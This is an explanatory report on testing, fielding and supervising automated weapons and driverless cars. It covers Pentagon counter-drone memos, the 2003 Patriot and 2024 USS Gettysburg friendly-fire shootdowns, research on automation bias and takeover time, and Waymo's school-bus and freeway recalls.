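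Finally, the software may change. According to the manual, training a network twice on the same data can produce two different networks. A retrained recogniser may therefore make new mistakes, even if its average score improves. If developers issue an update every two weeks, testers can't repeat a 150-day series of trials each time. They can rerun the independent pictures overnight, but every score they pass to the developers reveals a little about what the pictures contain. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps keep it useful.

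Some systems could keep learning in combat. The network that attacks would then differ from the one that passed testing, and the enemy could influence what it learns by showing it misleading scenes. The simplest precaution is to freeze the network before each mission and let it learn only between missions, when testers can check the new version.

### How fast to field new weapons

Pentagon leaders argue that delay also kills people. A base waiting for approval to use a counter-drone weapon has less protection from drones. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on such weapons, which ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises. Under the memo, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates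 new risk. Where tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals. A corrected version in November requires them to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

The argument is strong for this kind of weapon because its targets are machines, attacks on bases are already happening, and a second review of an unchanged system may find nothing new. But the memo also directs officials to reuse another unit's test results when commanders face the same threat, and units facing the same threat may have different bystanders nearby. A gun that is safe to fire at drones over a desert range may not be safe beside an airport. Recording only the risk of inaction would also bias the decision, although the September memo directs commanders to weigh the risk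 of using the weapon too.

For weapons in general, the Pentagon wants to use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which ones it buys in large numbers. Combat pits a weapon against an enemy who is really trying to survive, which no test range can do. An enemy can also change its camouflage during a 150-day test, so the results of a slow test may be out of date by the time it ends.

Combat is a poor way to measure a weapon's error rate, however. Suppose a unit launches 300 loitering munitions, and observers can establish what 200 of them hit. If all 200 hit valid targets, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.5 percent. The other 100 may have struck where nobody could watch, perhaps in a town behind enemy lines, where the error rate could be much higher. By the time the unit learns of any mistake, it has also hurt someone. Under the directive, operational use counts as fielding, so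 a combat deployment needs approval even if it is called an experiment.

Critics also doubt that enough testers remain to do the work. Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and said this would remove duplicated work and save $300 million a year. The office wrote manual 5000.101 and must approve the test plans for major weapons. According to Greenberg Traurig, a Senate proposal would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational testing. The command's testers would know the weapons and their users well, but they would work for the commander who wants those weapons in service.

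Speed and testing don't always conflict. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in 2025 that Pentagon test policies did not fully reflect the practice of leading companies. Those companies involve testers early and test in short cycles. A fault found in the design stage usually takes less time to fix than one found just before fielding. Interim approvals with narrow limits can also allow a weapon to be used sooner while testing continues. After 300 independent trials without an error, the commander would know that the munition's error rate is probably below one in 100. That might be acceptable against tanks in an area that civilians have left, while trials for use near towns continue.

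The sharpest dispute concerns the large AI models that the manual doesn't cover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow Claude to be used for such weapons or for mass surveillance. The June memorandum then ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on unless the government knows and approves.

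Anthropic's objection about reliability is a factual claim that testers could check with an independent data set and enough trials. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that a supplier shouldn't decide how the country fights, and that a model which shuts off in the middle of a battle would be dangerous, but neither argument answers that objection. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. Unless those methods cover generative models that choose targets, the Pentagon will have little basis for showing that Anthropic is wrong.

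## What operators must understand, and how to check that they do

Testing never finds every error, so many weapons and partly automated cars depend on a person to catch the rest. That person has to notice that the machine is about to do something wrong while there is still time to stop it. This takes specific knowledge, which differs from job to job:

| What to know | Driver of a partly automated car | Air-defence crew | Remote assistant for robotaxis |
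|---|---|---|---|
| Current mode | Whether the car is still steering | Whether the system waits for approval or fires unless stopped | Whether the car will wait for an answer |
| Next action | Whether it will brake for the stopped lorry | Which object it will fire at, and when | Which path it will take after a "yes" |
| Weak points | Faded lane markings, stationary objects | Aircraft that the software mistakes for missiles | Police directing traffic by hand |
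| Links to other systems | Maps and satellite positioning | Identification signals, data from other units | Traffic lights, the mobile network |
| Time to intervene | Often a few seconds | Sometimes under 10 seconds | Minutes if the car has parked, less in a live lane |

Mode confusion means acting as if a system were in a different mode from the one it is in. In 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where "33" meant 3,300 feet per minute, a far steeper descent. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it properly. Mode confusion and automation bias both contributed to the best-documented accidents with automated air defences.

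### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews had instructions not to use the automatic mode. But semi-automatic mode was too slow against the ballistic missiles that Iraq fired in 1991, so crews came to rely on the automatic mode.

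On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the battery seemed to be under attack. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide whether to fire.

Commanders then had the batteries put their launchers on standby, which was meant to give people a second look before firing. The software stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the software was in automatic mode, a ready launcher could fire,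 and the first one available did. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot died. Hawley writes that the officer either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, looked for the causes. It found that identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radio device on each aircraft answers an automatic challenge, had performed very poorly. IFF had also done so in many earlier exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Units also shared much less data than people assumed. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters.

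The task force also found that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only one in about 20,000 sorties, but they made up 2 of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units, or 18 percent. The tank recogniser likewise gave many false alarms because real targets were scarce.

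Turning the automation off would also have had a downside. The task force counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Crews were poorly prepared to question the system. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the training courses never covered these findings. Hawley reports that developers assumed operators would compensate for the errors and never tested that assumption. The Patriot community taught crews to react quickly and to trust the system without question, and an Army board of inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills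 at tracking everything else in the air had weakened.

The board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. His view is persuasive, since two crews made different mistakes within two weeks.

The remedies had mixed results. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, but asking permission can take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. The Army added more checks before firing, taught crews to question the software's classifications, and wrote new software to correct the faults of 2003. Hawley reports that crews still engaged friendly aircraft far too often in a 2006 test of that software. A decade later he wrote that similar errors continued in tests, particularly when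 events did not follow the test script.

### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed an F/A-18F after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. This time a person decided to fire. The captain believed he was shooting at cruise missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking the ships.

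TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment. The sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working that night. Link 16, the network through which ships and jets share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

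Such a belief changes how the crew interprets a missing reply. Suppose 2 percent of friendly jets fail to answer a working IFF, while missiles never answer. If an object doesn't answer, the odds that it is a missile rather than a friendly jet are then 50 times what they were before the challenge. If the IFF is broken, neither jets nor missiles answer, so a missing reply doesn't help the crew tell them apart. The crew therefore needed to know whether the IFF was working as well as whether the object had answered.

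Other sources of information were also weak. The crew had labelled the two jets "unknown" and thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage because a helicopter was landing on it, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had no part in planning that day's attack on the Houthis. When commanders reassigned strike jets to air defence, the captain was surprised enough to call his superiors.

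Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the officer responsible on the carrier group's staff did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so only an immediate order could have stopped the second. But the ship had also targeted a third jet, whose crew could have died because of the delay.

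The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent" but said people at several levels could have prevented it. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises insufficient joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning subordinates didn't challenge the captain strongly enough. The Navy removed him from command. It also found that the IFF software fault affected other ships. By December 2025, it had spent over $55 million correcting the ships' combat system.

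### An unexplained case from 2026

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had fired by mistake and the cause was under investigation. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the missiles, which would mean they did not come from a ground battery like the Patriot. In September the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026).

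Officials do not appear to have published a finding on why the mistake happened. If a fighter pilot fired, automation may have played little part, so it is too early to count this as another Patriot case.

### How fast people take over, and how well they watch

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in an accident. In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control from an automated car. The average time was 2.7 seconds, but drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they were holding a phone or tablet.

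The average takeover time is a poor basis for design, because the slowest drivers are the ones in danger. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulated motorway at 70 mph, with and without something to read, and asked them at random moments to take over in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which the car would travel about 60 to 800 metres. Under the UN rules for automated lane keeping, a car must normally give the driver at least 10 seconds before it starts to stop by itself. That is long enough for most people but not for the slowest in this experiment.

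A driver can also hold the wheel without being in control. Merat and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after taking over before their steering became steady.

Supervising is harder than it looks. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after half an hour. Mackworth ran the study because radar operators had the same difficulty.

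Operators can keep their eyes on the road and still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid an object in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one of the drivers hit the object while looking at it, unlike the safety driver in the Uber crash in Tempe, who had looked away. Many of them had expected the car to deal with the object, so reminders to watch the road couldn't have helped them.

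For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received a suggestion that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most.

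A short introductory course might therefore make operators more trusting without making them better judges. The study can't establish this, because the researchers measured people's knowledge and didn't assign it. The participants were also members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake.

Relying on a machine may weaken the skills needed to check it. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced an AI aid. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 percent after it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall. Hawley warns of the same loss of skill among Patriot crews and airline pilots.

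### What a distracted reviewer lets through

Suppose a machine errs in 2 percent of cases, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of its errors. In 10,000 cases, the machine makes 200 errors and the reviewer misses 20, or 0.2 percent of all cases. If the reviewer catches only 30 percent, because of haste or trust in the machine, 140 errors get through, or 1.4 percent of all cases.

Haste alone can have this effect. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, one reviewer can make 120 checks an hour. If 360 cases arrive each hour and the reviewer approves the other 240 without checking them, the catch rate falls from 90 percent to 30 percent, even though a person approved every case.

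A better machine can make the overall result worse. Suppose engineers cut the machine's error rate from 2 to 1 percent, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 30 percent of its errors instead of 90. In 10,000 cases, 70 errors then get through instead of 20. A second reviewer helps only if the two don't share a mistaken view of the situation. On the Gettysburg, more people looking at the same displays would still have seen two "unknown" objects.

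Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to the outcome. Their measure is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known:

human share = *H*(outcome | machine) / *H*(outcome)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a weapon recommends attacking in half of all cases and holding fire in the rest, and the operator overrules either recommendation one time in 50. The outcome then has 1 bit of uncertainty. Given the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

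−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 = 0.14 bits

The operator's share is about 14 percent, and it would be zero if the operator always agreed. Douer and Meyer conclude that the human share is often low even when people have major tasks, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. But a high share isn't necessarily good, because an operator who overruled the machine at random would also have a 14 percent share. The model also leaves out time pressure, which was decisive for the Tornado.

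Anna Mysyshyn made a similar point to the congressional commission, saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported.

### When every robotaxi asks at once

A remote assistant advises a driverless car or confirms its choices without steering it continuously. A car that can't determine whether a road is closed may stop and send pictures to the assistant, who tells it whether it can go round the cones. The car still drives itself, so a brief loss of the radio link doesn't leave it out of control. But a wrong answer can be dangerous, as in January 2024, when a Waymo car in San Francisco went through a red light after a remote assistant gave it an incorrect instruction.

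On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an assistant. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended the service.

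A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, fewer than seven assistants are busy on average, so a staff of 12 seems more than enough. If a power cut then makes each car ask again after only 10 minutes of driving, the 12 assistants can answer 1,440 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 33 minutes on average. It spends 10 of those minutes driving and about 23 stopped.

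Doubling the staff would cut the stop to about seven minutes. Eliminating the backlog would take nearly 40 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. If the cars requested help at only one dark signal in ten, the original 12 assistants could handle the requests. Waymo chose this kind of remedy and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

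The company also gave up some human checking. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when the fleet was small, and before removing one it needs evidence that the software's own decision is safe enough. It should also test the service with hundreds of simultaneous requests, because cars that pass their tests individually can still overload the people who handle their requests.

### Comparing the remedies

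Displays can help if they show how uncertain the system is. Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 people supervise a simulated car in snow, some of them with a display of the system's confidence. Those with the display took over faster when they had to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. But a display that shows high confidence based on a broken IFF could be worse than a blank screen, so displays should also show when each source last gave a valid reading.

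Explanations of AI advice have a weaker record. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people followed wrong advice less often when they were made to think before accepting it, for instance by having them make their own decision first. However, participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and a crew with 10 seconds has no time to work out its own answer first.

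Training on failures seems more promising. Bahner and colleagues (2008) taught 24 engineering students to run a simulated plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced its failures in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, but some students still followed a false diagnosis. The sample is small, and the Patriot tests suggest that adding a few failures to an old course isn't enough. Hawley wants longer training built around difficult cases, and postings long enough for crews to become experts.

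Having fewer modes would directly reduce mode confusion, though the evidence for this comes mainly from accidents. The Patriot has two firing modes and two launcher states, and it fires without further approval in only one of the four combinations. Designers could have required a separate command to fire before the system could enter that combination. This requirement would resemble the physical button on the Navy's drone boats, which works even if the operator is confused.

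A slower tempo gives people time to check. It may have little downside for a loitering munition over open country, but it can be fatal against ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack may require nearly autonomous operation, because crews who trust the system too little would be overwhelmed. Commanders should therefore be able to use the fast setting for missiles without also applying it to everything that looks like a missile.

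If there is time to redesign the system, removing a dangerous mode is probably the best first step because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Operators still need training and displays for situations the designers didn't foresee.

### Asking operators to predict

An instructor can test whether an operator understands the system by running a realistic scene in a simulator, freezing it, and having the operator write down what the system will do next, when, and what would make it do something else. The instructor then restarts the scene and compares the answer with what happens. This is a better test than the written exam or drill at the end of many courses, because an operator can pass both without understanding the system.

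The Department of Defense's operational-test manual already has testers check such predictions, including for moments when the system leaves its expected limits, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

The test scenes need to include many failures. If the machine errs in 5 of 100 scenes, an operator who always predicts that it will act correctly will score 95 percent without understanding it. Testers could use failures for half the scenes and score those separately. By the rule of three, 60 correct predictions in a row on varied failure scenes would show with 95 percent confidence that the operator mispredicts fewer than one in 20 such scenes.

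Some scenes should continue in real time, because predicting a mistake on a frozen screen is easier than stopping it within 10 seconds. Others should include broken equipment that still appears to work, so the operator has to notice that the information is bad. If many operators make the same wrong prediction, the designers should change the system before blaming the training. Operators need to repeat the test after any software update that changes the system's behaviour.

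In one scenario for a Patriot crew, the launchers could be on standby and the batteries in automatic mode, with a ballistic missile track on the display. The instructor would ask what happens if someone orders the launchers to ready. The battery could then fire without further action by the crew, so anyone who answers that the crew will be prepared to fire needs more training before taking charge of a real battery.

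## Release, software updates and watching the system in service

When an update changes how a system behaves, operators have to relearn it, and whoever approved the system may have to reconsider that approval. A robotaxi approved to operate with one version of its software can be running another a month later. The company and its regulators therefore have to keep deciding how widely to use the system, which updates to install and when to reduce its use.

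### Who has to prove what

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none tests how well software drives, so a company can put a robotaxi with ordinary controls on the road without federal approval of its driving. If NHTSA, the federal regulator, suspects a safety defect, it has to gather evidence before it can order a recall, although companies usually recall vehicles voluntarily first. The agency can start investigating quickly, but the cars may already be in service. It opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

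California requires a company to get a permit to test with a safety driver, then one to test without a driver, and then one to deploy. Rules approved in April 2026 require 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Those miles can't establish safety by themselves. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the injury crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one. A separate state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides who may charge passengers, and it approved a Waymo request on 14 August (CPUC, 2026).

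Waymo faced both systems in the same week of November 2026. NHTSA began examining whether an earlier repair had stopped the company's cars from passing school buses, and the cars stayed on the same streets during the examination. California restricted Waymo's permit to take the cars off its freeways, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. They stay off until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. When the evidence is ambiguous, the cars therefore stay in service under the federal process but off the freeways under California's.

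The United Nations forum for vehicle rules was due to vote in June 2026 on a regulation for all kinds of automated driving systems. The draft requires a safety case, an audited safety management system, tests, and reports on performance in service. In Europe and Japan, a national authority would check these before sale. A parallel text would let countries such as the United States keep self-certification. The regulation could not take effect before early 2027, even with a vote in June.

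In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed Part 108 to replace case-by-case permission for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards the agency has accepted. Operators would need a permit for smaller operations, or a certificate and a safety management system for larger ones. Until a final rule takes effect, operators need individual waivers or approvals.

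The proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require makers of driverless trucks to have a safety case. ULSE, which publishes the safety-case standard UL 4600 and so has an interest in the bill, says makers would have to show that their trucks are at least as safe as ones without an automated driving system. That benchmark is vague, since a truck's safety depends on who is driving it. Whichever driver the regulator chose for the comparison, Aurora's 250,000 driverless miles would be far too few to show this, so the case would have to rely mostly on tests and simulation.

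| Route | Who has to prove what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US self-certification | The regulator has to show a defect | In force |
| California permits | The company has to show readiness, and show it again after a restriction | In force, with new rules since April 2026 |
| UN regulation | The company has to satisfy an approval authority, except where countries use self-certification | Vote due in June 2026 |
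| Part 108 | The drone maker declares compliance, and the operator applies for permission | Proposed in August 2025 |
| BUILD America 250 Act | The truck maker has to argue that its truck is at least as safe | Bill |

### Widening in steps and pulling back

Companies usually release a new feature to a small group first. Waymo opened freeway rides in November 2025 to a select group of riders in three regions, according to ABC11's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* (2025). A year later, they were available in five of the company's 13 areas, Scripps News reported.

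A small release limits the harm from a mistake, but engineers will find the mistake only if the cars meet the situation that causes it. Suppose a fault makes a car pass one stopped school bus in 200. Engineers need about 600 encounters for a 95 percent chance of seeing it happen. If each car meets one stopped bus every five school days, a trial with 150 cars would take 20 school days, and a fleet of 3,000 would take one. In July, when schools are closed, neither would expose the fault. The company should therefore set the length of each stage by the number of relevant encounters, not by days or total miles.

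Before the release, the company should also write down its thresholds for widening the service and for pulling back, because they differ greatly. Suppose it will accept one entry into a closed lane for every 10,000 closures its cars pass, and they pass 500 in the first month. If the cars meet that limit, the chance of two or more independent entries is about one in 800. Two entries at different sites are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, and the company should pull back at once. But 500 closures without an entry don't justify widening the service. By the rule of three, that takes about 30,000 closures without an entry.

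Several cars entering the same closure may count as one event in this calculation, since they run the same software and encounter the same cones. But after the first car enters, the company can send every other car a map update that keeps it off that stretch of road, so a second car shouldn't enter at all.

An operator can restrict how its vehicles are used without new software. After Waymo cars drove into standing water in 2026, the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it worked on a repair. All affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. The changes may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because of cars entering flooded streets.

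Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can also temporarily bar automated vehicles from an area, and any already inside must leave, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### What an update can break

Waymo's cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. These features caused no known problem at stopped school buses until a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus would then sometimes classify itself as being in the way and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

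An engineer who retested only the prediction software might have found nothing wrong, because the danger arose when another part of the system used the predictions. To decide what to retest, engineers need to trace everything that depends on the changed component. In a car, nearly every decision depends on prediction, so engineers have to re-examine most of the safety case after changing the prediction method, but almost none of it after changing the layout of the passenger's screen.

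Engineers can then run the old and new versions on the same recorded driving and compare their decisions. Suppose a company has recordings of 100,000 stops for buses, pedestrians and police, and the new version would move off earlier in 300 of them. A few people can watch those 300 in a few days. This check might well have caught the school-bus fault if the recordings included enough stopped buses. It can't reveal a mistake that both versions make, so the engineers still have to run their full set of scenarios.

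A repair needs the same checks as any other change, but an urgent one is easy to rush. Waymo released its school-bus repair outside the normal schedule and included other improvements to how the cars behave near buses. Bundling changes can save time, but makes it harder to tell what effect each one had.

### School buses: a repair and what followed

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025, soon after the August release reached most of the fleet. In October NHTSA opened an investigation into a car that had passed a bus in Georgia while students were getting off. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

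On 30 October a safety committee at Waymo decided to issue the repair, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed it in all the affected cars. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a legal record of a repair that Waymo had already made, so no car had to go to a workshop. Waymo filed an earlier recall even longer after the repair began, in May 2025, for software it had started replacing in November 2024, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

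Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The Austin school district had reason to doubt this, because five of the 19 cases it had documented since the start of the school year came after Waymo had told it about the update, according to The Robot Report. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), NHTSA official Topka asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

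The district's count was already a warning, because it gave no sign that the repair had worked. The district counted fourteen cases in about eleven weeks, or 1.3 a week, and five in just over three weeks of November, or 1.5 a week. These numbers are too small to show that the repair had failed, and some of the cars may not have received it yet. On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the last car got the update, a Waymo passed an Austin bus that was loading students, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

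NHTSA opened its formal query into the remedy only in November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

That may be real progress, but citations are a weak measure of it. A car gets a citation only if somebody records the event and the police act on it, and the first case that Waymo's own monitoring found did not lead to one. Schools were also closed for more than two months of that period.

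Waymo could have learned more by counting, from 17 November 2025, every stopped school bus its cars met and every time a car moved off early, whatever the cause. A company that counts only the events produced by a cause it has repaired can miss a second cause of the same behaviour. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the later cases.

### Closed freeway lanes: a recall and another recall

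The freeway problem developed in a similar way. Waymo's filings and press reports on them give this sequence for 2026:

| Dates | Entries into closed lanes or construction zones | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, then recalled 3,871 vehicles in June |
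| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Limited where the cars could drive on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Added restrictions, stopped freeway service and recalled 4,488 vehicles |

In Phoenix, Waymo's cars drove past signs saying the ramps were closed. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, either because they failed to recognise the construction zone or because they prioritised avoiding another hazard. The June remedy improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and made a car slow down when it might be inside one, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo began installing the remedy on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

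This mistake partly resembled the one at school buses. In both cases the software followed a sensible rule, such as not holding up a bus, when it should have followed a more important one. A company that finds one such conflict has reason to look for others, for example by listing every rule that can make a waiting car move.

The second November recall also involved a car that moved too soon. In May a Waymo stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic, but passing vehicles blocked its view of the officer. Once they had passed, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

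The closed-lane recall, number 26E086, covers both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The June recall covered only the fifth. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem when it announced the new recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

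Waymo pointed out that the October and November entries caused no collisions or injuries, but with only 11 entries, the true chance of a collision per entry could still be almost one in four. The company also cites its low rate of injury crashes, but that figure excludes freeways. Waymo's practical response was stronger than these arguments, because it also suspended freeway rides in other states, where California's order didn't apply, and said it would continue testing with specialists behind the wheel.

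Waymo could have discovered the remedy's failure sooner. Its cars drove into closures 13 times in 38 days of spring and 11 times in 40 days of autumn, while the recalled fleet grew by only 16 percent. Without knowing how many closures the cars passed, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the remedy reduced the risk at each one. Waymo could have worked this out by comparing its trip logs with road agencies' lists of planned closures. It could also have counted the closures that its cars recognised late but still avoided, which would probably have given a warning before any car drove in.

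A strict rule for restricting service would have helped even without that analysis. If Waymo had committed in June to suspending freeway rides near roadworks after the first new entry, it would have acted in October, and most of the ten later entries would probably not have happened. The disadvantage is that passengers would lose a useful service while engineers investigated what might be a fluke. But a few weeks of slower trips seem justified when the fault puts road workers at risk and the company had already recalled its cars to fix it.

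The first version of the June recall filing described the remedy in general terms. The July version explained what the software would do differently, but neither version included test results. A regulator could ask how many closures the company tested, how many failures it found, and what result would make it withdraw its claim.

### What incident reports miss

Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, the more serious ones within five days and others monthly. One five-day report, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), covers a Waymo that crashed while changing lanes on an Arizona highway and needed towing. It lists the severity of any injury as "unknown". A monthly report, also from Platform Aeronaut, covers a crash between an SUV and a stopped Waymo, with only property damage. Companies submit these reports themselves, and the reports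 don't establish fault.

The biggest gap in crash reporting is that it misses very dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases behind the 2025 recall or in the autumn freeway entries, so crash reports would not have revealed either problem. Regulators had to rely on other sources, including a school district and the company itself.

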